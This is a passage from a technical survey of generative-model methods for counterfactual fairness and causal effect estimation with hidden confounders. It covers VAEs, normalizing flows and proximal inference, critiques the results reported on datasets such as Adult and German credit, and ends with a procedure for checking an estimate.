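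Kim and colleagues penalise the total correlation, the KL divergence between q(A, Z_r, Z_d) and q(A, Z_r) q(Z_d), to keep Z_d separate from A and Z_r. Neither distribution has a simple formula, so they train a second network to distinguish real combinations of A, Z_r and Z_d from ones in which Z_d has been shuffled between people. Each real combination adds log(D/(1 − D)) to the penalty, where D is the probability the network gives it of being real. If the network can only guess, D = 0.5 and the combination adds nothing, while D = 0.8 adds 1.39. The autoencoder and the second network train against each other until, ideally, the second network can't detect the shuffling.

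They tested the model on Adult, with race, age and native country in X_r and the other features in X_d. The table shows the estimated total effect of sex on the probability of a high income. The last column adds up the errors in the effect for four subgroups defined by race and native country:

| Model | Total effect | Sum of subgroup errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.194 | – |
| DCEVAE | 0.183 | 0.092 |
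| Pfohl and colleagues' VAE | 0.148 | 0.179 |
| Original causal effect VAE | 0.095 | 0.340 |
| CausalGAN, with the full graph | 0.196 | 0.137 |

(CausalGAN uses two competing networks instead of an encoder.) The original causal effect VAE's estimate was only half the reference effect, as we would expect if its latent variable had stored a copy of sex.

The reference value of 0.194 depends on a causal graph that the researchers assumed, since nobody knows what these people would have earned as the other sex. If sex is a root of that graph, the total effect equals the raw gap between men and women, and a model could match it without learning anything about mediators. Fawkes and colleagues' argument that the Adult dataset cannot support a model with sex as a root applies to the reference as much as to the estimates. The subgroup errors are a slightly harder test, but they rely on the same graph.

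Kim and colleagues also altered photographs of celebrities, where mistakes are visible. Moustaches are correlated with being male, but adding one to a photograph of a woman should not change her apparent sex. A classifier assigned the same sex before and after the change in 94% of the DCEVAE's images, compared with 85% for Pfohl and colleagues' model. But for every VAE in the comparison, the classifier's accuracy on the moustache itself was only about 50%, so it may have assigned the same sex to some images because the model had changed them little.

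The model still assumes that nothing unmeasured links Z_d to Z_r or to A. If family wealth affected both a feature in X_r and one in X_d, the penalty would penalize a real dependence between Z_r and Z_d.

### Structured latent variables and unrecorded attributes

*Disentangled Representation with Causal Constraints for Counterfactual Fairness* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents CF-VAE, a model with one latent variable for each broad concept, such as intelligence or career. The analyst draws arrows between these concepts instead of between all the features. If the first concept affects the second with weight 1, the model adds the first latent variable to the second. Penalties make the original latent variables independent of each other and of the protected attributes. Any standard predictor can then use the resulting representation.

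A logistic regression on these variables predicted income in Adult with 80.1% accuracy, compared with 80.2% for one that used all the features. Flipping the protected attributes changed 3.1% of its predictions, compared with 6.8% for the model with all the features. But this test leaves every other feature unchanged, so it measures only the direct effect. The encoder also computes the concepts without using A, so it has the same weakness as FCVAE-2 when A affects the features. The proof that the predictions are counterfactually fair assumes "perfect representation learning", which such an encoder cannot achieve.

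*Fairness without the sensitive attribute via Causal Variational Autoencoder* addresses the case of an insurer that is not allowed to ask customers about their origin or religion. The analyst again separates the features that the attribute affects from those that it does not. The encoder infers a latent variable that explains the affected features and the outcome, and a penalty keeps this variable independent of the other features. The latent variable stands in for the unrecorded attribute, and a second penalty makes the predictions independent of it.

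The researchers hid sex in the Adult data and used it only to check the results. Without the second penalty, the model predicted a high income for one sex at 29.5% of the rate for the other. With the penalty, the figure rose to 83.1%, with a slight loss of accuracy. The method aims at demographic parity or equalised odds, not at counterfactuals. Its latent variable also absorbs every other unmeasured influence on the outcome. In the employer's data, those influences would include talent, so a predictor independent of the latent variable would lose information about talent too.

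### Flows instead of encoders

All these encoders only approximate a person's background terms. A normalizing flow is a neural network that can be inverted exactly, so it needs no separate encoder. *Causal normalizing flows* (2023) applies one to structural causal models. The network turns a person's features into one background term per variable, and its inverse turns those terms back into the same features. Training maximises the exact probability of the data instead of a lower bound on it.

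For our applicant with A = 1 and a mark of 58, a well-trained flow would compute a background term of 0.90, measured in standard deviations above her group's average. We then set A = 0 and run the flow in reverse, which gives a mark of 66, as before. The analyst must supply at least a causal order of the variables. If the full graph is known, a single-layer version can exclude every arrow that is not in it.

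A flow also reduces the leak that the MMD penalty was meant to stop. It can fit a different distribution of marks for every combination of A and C, so it could learn the 16-point loss at poorly funded schools instead of leaving it in the background term. In a simulation with three variables and non-linear equations, the flow's average error on counterfactuals was 0.13, compared with 4.19 for VACA, a VAE that was also given the causal graph.

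The researchers then compared classifiers on the German credit data, with sex as the protected attribute. The scores are F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, with 100 as the maximum:

| Inputs to the classifier | Logistic regression | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 72.3 | 76.0 |
| All except sex | 72.4 | 76.8 |
| Only features that sex does not affect | 59.7 | 68.3 |
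| Background terms, except the one for sex | 73.1 | 77.4 |

Using the background terms did not detectably lower scores, but scores varied by several points between runs, which could have hidden a small drop. The measured unfairness of these classifiers was zero, which was almost guaranteed because the same flow supplied both the background terms and the counterfactuals.

Flows lack the VAE's main attraction, a latent variable for a hidden confounder. *Causal normalizing flows* lists this among its limitations, and adds that training does not check whether the background terms are independent of each other. The method also assumes that each variable rises with its own background term, so a person keeps the same rank among people with the same causes when we switch A. We cannot check from data whether ranks are kept in this way. In Silva's example of the woman who scored 80 on a test, the assumption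 amounts to setting ρ = 1.

Despite these limits, researchers have used flows when there are many features and the causal graph is only rough. Majumdar and colleagues chose a flow for their study of loan terms partly because it can treat several variables as a block, without arrows between them.

### Generated records for audits and training

A model that generates counterfactuals can also produce whole datasets. Helwegen and colleagues suggest using them to audit a program whose workings are secret. The auditor generates two sets of records that differ only in ways that should not matter, runs the program on both, and compares the predictions. The auditor doesn't need access to the program's code, but errors in the generator will look like unfairness in the program, or hide it.

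Generative models can also add counterfactual records to a classifier's training data. *Causally Consistent Normalizing Flow* (2024) does this for German credit applicants, so that the classifier also learns from records with the applicant's sex switched. Alternatively, the flow itself can classify applicants, with the background term for credit risk set to its average. With both methods, switching an applicant's sex changed the prediction less often.

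Diffusion models, a newer kind of generator, learn to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in many small steps. The tables they generate resemble the real ones more closely, but this means they also reproduce any bias in the real data. To obtain counterfactuals, one can train a diffusion model for each variable given its direct causes, run it backwards to find the noise that corresponds to a person's value, and generate the value again with A switched. The noise has the same role as the background term in a flow, and a hidden confounder causes the same problem.

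In *FAIRCAUSESYN*, Nagesh, Wang and Rahmani (2025) used a language model to generate tables of synthetic health data. They aimed to preserve the direct, indirect and spurious effects of a protected attribute, which earlier generators had not tried to control. They put selected real records into a prompt and asked the model for new ones. A separate module checked each batch for fairness and resemblance to the real data, and they revised the prompt until a batch passed.

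The real data covered 299 heart-failure patients, with sex as the protected attribute and death as the outcome. These are the effects in percentage points:

| | Real data | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Total gap | −1.2 | −4.9 |
| Direct effect | −4.8 | −4.3 |
| Indirect effect | −4.7 | 0.0 |
| Spurious effect | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Nagesh and colleagues report that the synthetic data differ from the real data by less than 10%. This is true only if they mean percentage points, and a dataset with no effects would also meet that standard. The synthetic data lost the indirect effect, which a causally faithful generator should have reproduced.

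They also report that using synthetic data to train a causally fair predictor reduced bias by 70%. The direct effect fell from 0.7 points to 0.2, a small change for such a small sample. The indirect effect fell from 5.4 points to 0.8, but it was already absent from the synthetic data before they trained the predictor. The graph is also doubtful because it treats the length of follow-up as a mediator that affects survival. A patient's death ends the follow-up, so that arrow should probably point the other way.

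## Checking whether the latent-variable estimates can be trusted

The theorems behind the causal effect VAE (CEVAE) and the fair causal VAE (FCVAE) both assume, in Madras and colleagues' words, that "the full joint distribution is successfully recovered". That distribution includes the hidden confounder Z, but training can only make a model match the distribution of the observed variables, and models that imply different causal effects may match it equally well.

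### Three models that fit the same data

We can construct such models by hand. Take the linear example with two proxies, in which the treatment T has an effect of 0.5 on the outcome Y, and suppose an analyst allows for two latent variables, Z₁ and Z₂, instead of one. In each model below, both proxies equal Z₁ plus noise of variance 1:

| Treatment | Outcome | Noise variance (T, Y) | Effect of T on Y |
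|---|---|---|---|
| T = Z₁ + noise | Y = 2Z₁ + 0.5T + noise | 1, 1 | 0.5 |
| T = Z₁ + 0.5Z₂ + noise | Y = 2.5Z₁ + Z₂ + noise | 0.75, 0.25 | 0 |
| T = Z₁ + 0.5Z₂ + noise | Y = 1.5Z₁ − Z₂ + T + noise | 0.75, 0.25 | 1 |

All the models give the observed variables the same variances and covariances, including a variance of 2 for T and a covariance of 3 between T and Y. Since the variables are normally distributed, we can't tell the models apart with any amount of data. An encoder that receives the proxies, treatment and outcome can match the exact posterior in each model (after rotating the latent axes, if necessary), so the ELBO is also the same. The effect is identifiable only if we know there is a single latent variable.

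Rissanen and Marttinen therefore look for two properties in a latent-variable model, model identifiability and consistency. A model is identifiable if every solution that maximises its training objective implies the same effect. Its estimates are consistent if they approach the true effect as the amount of data grows. This sense of consistency differs from the consistency condition for treatment effects. An identifiable model may still be inconsistent, because it can converge reliably to a wrong answer. In *β-Intact-VAE*, Wu and Fukumizu (2021) warn that a model without identification can "fail silently", fitting the data perfectly while its estimate converges to the wrong value or does not converge.

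### Where the causal effect VAE succeeded and failed

Rissanen and Marttinen tested the CEVAE on data with known effects. For most of the simulated data, they measured how far the estimated distribution of outcomes under each treatment was from the true one, averaged over the treatments in the data. This is stricter than checking the difference between two treatments, because the estimated difference can be right even if both estimates are wrong by the same amount.

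On linear data with normally distributed variables, the standard CEVAE's error shrank steadily as the sample grew, even though its three-layer neural networks and ten latent dimensions were far more than the problem needed. The same happened with four other sets of parameters.

They then showed that this success was not guaranteed. A linear CEVAE with two latent dimensions, started from deliberately chosen parameters, converged to a wrong effect, although its ELBO was indistinguishable from a correct model's. It had used one dimension for the proxies and partly used the other for treatment and outcome, as in the table above. This rarely happened from random starting points, and never with the standard CEVAE, because the encoder left the unneeded dimensions at their prior and used only one (posterior collapse).

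Posterior collapse helped here, although researchers usually regard it as a defect and *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) links it to the loss of identifiability. When Rissanen and Marttinen discouraged collapse by weakening the KL term early in training, twenty runs of a ten-dimensional linear model on 2,000 records gave different, wrong estimates of the effect. A one-dimensional model gave the right estimate, but its final loss was no better than that of the ten-dimensional runs.

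The next datasets contained only binary variables, including the confounder. Under the paper's parameters, treatment in the main dataset lowers the chance of the outcome by 16.5 percentage points, while a raw comparison shows a rise of about 3 points. The standard CEVAE, which has a normally distributed latent variable, gave reasonable estimates but did not converge to the true effect, whereas the method of Miao and colleagues did. The CEVAE also failed on three of four further datasets, and on the remaining one the raw comparison was already almost right.

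Counting parameters suggests why. If two proxies, a treatment and an outcome are all yes-or-no variables, their joint distribution has 15 independent probabilities. A model with a yes-or-no confounder has 11 parameters to fit to these. A model with a three-category confounder has 17, more than the data can determine, and one with a continuous latent variable and flexible networks has even more freedom. A CEVAE with a yes-or-no latent variable performed very well on the main dataset but seemed to get stuck in poor solutions on some others.

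Using a single latent dimension is not always safer. Rissanen and Marttinen added a third proxy of high-variance noise to the linear data and mixed the three proxies together. A CEVAE with two latent dimensions then estimated the effect correctly, but one with a single dimension did not, probably because it used that dimension to represent the noise.

### Copied proxies and the weight on reconstruction

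The estimates can also fail when proxies resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the confounder, such as when two database fields are filled in from the same form. Suppose the latent variable stores a proxy, and training makes the stored value ten times as precise. The KL penalty and the reconstruction term for that proxy both rise by log 10, or about 2.3, so the ELBO does not change. If the data also contain an exact copy of the proxy, the reconstruction term rises by 4.6 instead. The ELBO can then grow without limit while the latent variables come to record the proxies. Rissanen and Marttinen prove that the estimated effect converges to the one we would get by adjusting for the proxies directly, as if there were no hidden confounder.

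In their experiment the copies also had a little noise of their own, but the result was the same. An obvious remedy is to reduce the weight on reconstructing the proxies. With a true effect of 1, this is what happened on 20,000 records (the figure of 1.17 is the one that direct adjustment gives with their parameters):

| Weight on the proxies | Estimated effect | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | About 1.17 | Direct adjustment for the proxies |
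| 0.5 | About 1.00 | Correct |
| 0 | About 1.24 | No adjustment at all |

A weight of one half works because every proxy appears twice, but in real data nobody knows how many times the features effectively repeat each other.

To see whether this happens with realistic features, they rebuilt the infant health data to follow the CEVAE's graph. They hid one feature, generated treatment and outcome from it, and used another VAE to produce many more records. As the sample grew, the estimates converged to the values given by direct adjustment. Lower weights made some estimates roughly correct, but no weight worked consistently. We don't know that the effect is identifiable from these proxies, so the errors may come partly from the data, but the agreement with direct adjustment suggests the same mechanism.

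Images of handwritten digits were even harder to use as proxies. With the images at full weight, the estimates were still fluctuating after 500 passes through the data. At a weight of 0.05 the estimates were almost exactly right, but weights of 0.1 and 0.01 gave wrong answers. The researchers could tell that 0.05 was the best weight only because they knew the true effect.

Another test used the twins data from the original CEVAE paper. Ten training runs on the same 10,000 records gave different effect estimates, and using 50,000 records did not help. Some runs with a slightly better final loss had worse estimates, so picking the run with the best loss would not have solved the problem.

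### Which failures apply to the fair causal VAE

Rissanen and Marttinen did not test the FCVAE. Their proof that a linear CEVAE is consistent requires an encoder that receives both treatment and outcome, and the FCVAE's encoder receives neither. Their positive results on linear data therefore do not carry over to the FCVAE, which fits the bias we calculated earlier for its encoder.

The CEVAE's trouble with categorical confounders probably carries over to the FCVAE. If everyone in a dataset had the same value of A, the FCVAE's decoder would be the same as a CEVAE's, with a normally distributed latent variable even though the true confounder may be categorical. Using separate arms for each group doesn't correct this.

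The ambiguity between the three models in the opening table should be less of a problem for the FCVAE. Z₂ affects only treatment and outcome, so an encoder that receives neither has no information about it, and using Z₂ in the decoder could only make the fit worse. FCVAE estimates may therefore vary less from run to run than CEVAE estimates. But they could all be close to the direct-adjustment estimate, and an analyst might mistake that stability for accuracy. The infant health result calls for particular caution because Madras and colleagues used features from the same trial, and their model also has to reconstruct all of them.

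Estimates of A's effects depend less on Z. A is a root in the FCVAE's graph, so its average effect on treatment or outcome is the difference between the group averages, regardless of Z. Errors in estimating Z matter when we divide that effect into a direct part and a part through treatment, estimate it for one person, or decide whom to treat.

### Methods with stronger guarantees

One response is a VAE whose latent variable can be determined from the data. *Intact-VAE* (Wu and Fukumizu, 2021) proposed such a model for hidden confounding. In the version in *β-Intact-VAE*, the prior for Z depends on a person's features and treatment instead of being the same for everyone. The outcome network must be injective, meaning that different values of Z give different expected outcomes. If the prior varies enough between people, two versions of the model with the same fit can differ only by stretching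 and shifting Z. Under further conditions, the treatment effect is then identifiable.

*Towards Principled Causal Effect Estimation by Deep Identifiable Models* (2021), also by Wu and Fukumizu, proves identification only if the measured features include every confounder, and leaves hidden confounding to future work. *β-Intact-VAE* makes the same assumption to address a different problem, in which similar people all received the same treatment. An FCVAE is meant to handle hidden confounding, which these proofs assume is absent.

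**Proximal causal inference** keeps the hidden confounder but avoids inferring it. This approach grew out of the work of Miao and colleagues, who allowed one proxy to affect the treatment directly and another to affect the outcome, but neither to affect both. The analyst must decide which proxies are treatment-side (X₁) and which are outcome-side (X₂), and the two kinds must have no direct link to each other. The next step is to look for a bridge function h that satisfies

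E[Y | X₁, T] = E[h(X₂, T) | X₁, T].

The effect of treatment is the average change in h when we switch T. In our linear example, h has the form bX₂ + cT. Its covariances with X₁ and T must match those of Y, which gives b + c = 2.5 and b + 2c = 3. The solution is b = 2 and c = 0.5, and c is the true effect.

The guarantee depends on completeness, which roughly means that every aspect of the confounder must be reflected in the proxies. If the proxies depended only on Z², for example, we could not use them to tell whether Z was positive or negative, and that part of the confounding would remain. In *ProximalFM*, Muller, Kharel and colleagues (2026) note that completeness cannot be tested with observational data. They could not strictly guarantee it even in their own simulations, so they only ensured that the proxies had more dimensions than the confounder.

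In a fairness analysis, the protected attribute A would be one of the measured confounders, and the conditions would have to hold within each group defined by A. A bank that decides loans by recorded income could use it as a treatment-side proxy only if income had no direct effect on repayment.

Finding h is difficult when it can have any form. *Coupling Generative Modeling and an Autoencoder with the Causal Bridge* (2025) uses a generative model to sample the outcome-side proxy, which helps to estimate h. Muller and colleagues train a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on many datasets simulated to satisfy the structural conditions. Given a new dataset, it outputs a probability distribution for the effect with no further training. It outperformed other methods most clearly when confounding was strong and the proxies were weak. But when they simulated data from real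 features, its uncertainty ranges were too narrow, and the problem grew worse with more data. On a physical apparatus with a known causal graph, methods that simply adjusted for the measured variables beat all the proximal ones, though this test covered only twelve configurations.

**Knowing the measurement error** can make a single proxy sufficient. *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* (Vollmer, Pfister and Weichwald, 2026) extends the idea behind the school's survey question with a known error rate. The proxy must be an injective function of the confounder plus independent noise whose distribution the analyst knows. Normal noise and many other common kinds satisfy the remaining technical condition. Analysts sometimes do know the distribution, as with the noise the US Census Bureau adds to its data to protect privacy.

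In four simulations, the new method gave results close to those from adjusting for the true confounder, while the CEVAE generally had larger errors. The CEVAE was at a disadvantage because it does not receive the noise distribution. In the linear simulation, it must estimate seven parameters from the six variances and covariances of the proxy, treatment and outcome, so its data do not determine the effect. The new method also did well on measurements from an optical apparatus. Adjusting directly for the proxy worked about as well when there was little noise, but worse than the new method when there was more.

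**Flows with hidden confounders** offer a broader guarantee. The causal normalizing flows described earlier had no latent variable for a hidden confounder. *DeCaFlow* (Almodóvar, Javaloy and colleagues, 2025) adds one by combining flows with variational inference. After one round of training, the model correctly estimates every effect that is identifiable from the causal graph, using proxies where the graph alone is not enough. It outperformed existing methods in tests on hundreds of causal questions about a dataset with three hidden confounders.

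This guarantee requires the analyst to supply the whole causal graph, including where the hidden confounders act, and it applies to continuous variables. Many protected attributes, treatments and decisions are not continuous. Almodóvar and colleagues also show that their model's counterfactuals are identifiable whenever the corresponding interventions are, but the coin example rules out a general result of this kind for yes-or-no variables.

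*Controlling for discrete unmeasured confounding in nonlinear causal models* (2024) uses a flow for confounders with a limited number of categories. It reports in a footnote that VAEs did not exactly recover the true effect even in the simplest linear version, and it suggests that the exact likelihood of a flow is critical. This doesn't contradict the CEVAE's success on linear data, where the confounder was normally distributed. A method's name may not show whether it handles hidden confounders, since the "deconfounding flows" in *Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations* (2026) assume there are none.

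An analyst who can't defend any of these assumptions can report a range of effects. *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) uses a VAE with a categorical confounder to explore different causal explanations of the same data and the predictions that follow from each. Zhu and colleagues describe a method that trains a generator to find the largest and smallest average effects compatible with the data. Such a search can miss some explanations, so the true range may be wider than reported.

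### A procedure for checking an estimate

An organisation that has trained an FCVAE on its own records can use the following checks to judge how far to trust the result. They start with simulated data and move on to real data.

The analyst can test the model on simulated data that resembles the real data. This involves keeping the real features, hiding one that plausibly resembles the missing confounder, and generating treatments and outcomes with known effects. The analyst then trains the model on increasingly large samples. If the error levels off well above zero, as it did for the CEVAE with binary data, that is a bad sign. The analyst should repeat the test with a categorical confounder and with several confounders at once, because a simulation that copies the model's own assumptions is too easy. A good result shows that the method can work under the simulated conditions, but not that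 the real confounder behaves like the simulated one.

The analyst can test the estimated effect by retraining the model from different random starting points, with one, two, five and ten latent dimensions, with normal and categorical priors, and with lower weights on reconstructing the features. If the effect changes while the fit hardly does, the data are not determining it. Comparing ELBOs cannot show which weight is right, because changing the weight changes the quantity that training maximises. A weight chosen in the simulation may also be wrong for the real data, so the analyst should report the whole spread of estimates. Even if the estimates all agree, they may share an error, as the infant health estimates did when they converged on the result of direct adjustment.

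The FCVAE estimate can be compared with the raw difference in outcomes between treated and untreated people, and with plain adjustment, which uses an ordinary model of the outcome given the treatment, the features and A. In the linear example, the raw estimate is 1.5, plain adjustment gives 1.0 and the true effect is 0.5. An FCVAE estimate of 1.0 would mean that the latent variable had contributed nothing. An estimate of 1.2 would be worse, since it would suggest that noise in the encoder had let some of the measured confounding back in. Agreement with plain adjustment is harmless only if the features almost determine the confounder. A clear difference doesn't show which estimate is right, or whether either is. Where the proxies allow it, a proximal estimate is a useful further check because it relies on different assumptions.

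To test whether the latent variable Z predicts A, one can draw a value of Z from the encoder for each person, train a classifier to predict A from it, and measure the classifier's accuracy on people it has not seen. With two groups of equal size, accuracy well above 50% is a bad result because it suggests that Z has stored information about A, as it apparently did in CVAE-A. The test should use random draws rather than the encoder's means. If the proxies are noisier in one group, that group's means are less spread out even in a correct model, and a classifier could use this difference to predict A.

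Accuracy near 50% when predicting A from Z does not show that Z is the confounder. A latent variable that has collapsed to its prior also passes this test, so the analyst should also confirm that Z helps to predict treatment and outcome. And if selection has made the real confounder depend on A, as among the law-school applicants, a Z that passes the test is not that confounder.

For each group, the simulation should report the error in the estimated effect, the share of people for whom the model picks the wrong treatment, and how often the 95% intervals contain the true value. An average across groups can hide a model that works for only one of them. Suppose that in the linear example the proxies have a noise variance of 1 in the first group and 4 in the second, perhaps because officials keep poorer records on the second. A model that only adjusts for the proxies would estimate an effect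 of 1.0 in the first group and 1.3 in the second, although the true effect is 0.5 in both. If each unit of treatment also does harm equal to 1.2 units of outcome, the organisation would treat only the second group, and treatment would do its members more harm than good. Even when errors are equal across groups, they can be large, and the real groups may differ in ways that the simulation left out.

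**A small randomised trial, where possible, can check the model directly.** Zhu and colleagues describe methods that go further and use a small randomised sample to correct estimates from a large set of ordinary records. A job-training programme with more applicants than places could allocate some of the places by lottery. With 200 people in each arm and success rates near 50%, the trial would measure the average effect to within about 10 percentage points. It could distinguish an effect of 28 points from one of 10, but not 15 from 10. A model that agrees with the trial could still be wrong about particular people or small groups. The trial also couldn't test the effects of the protected attribute, because a lottery can't assign it.
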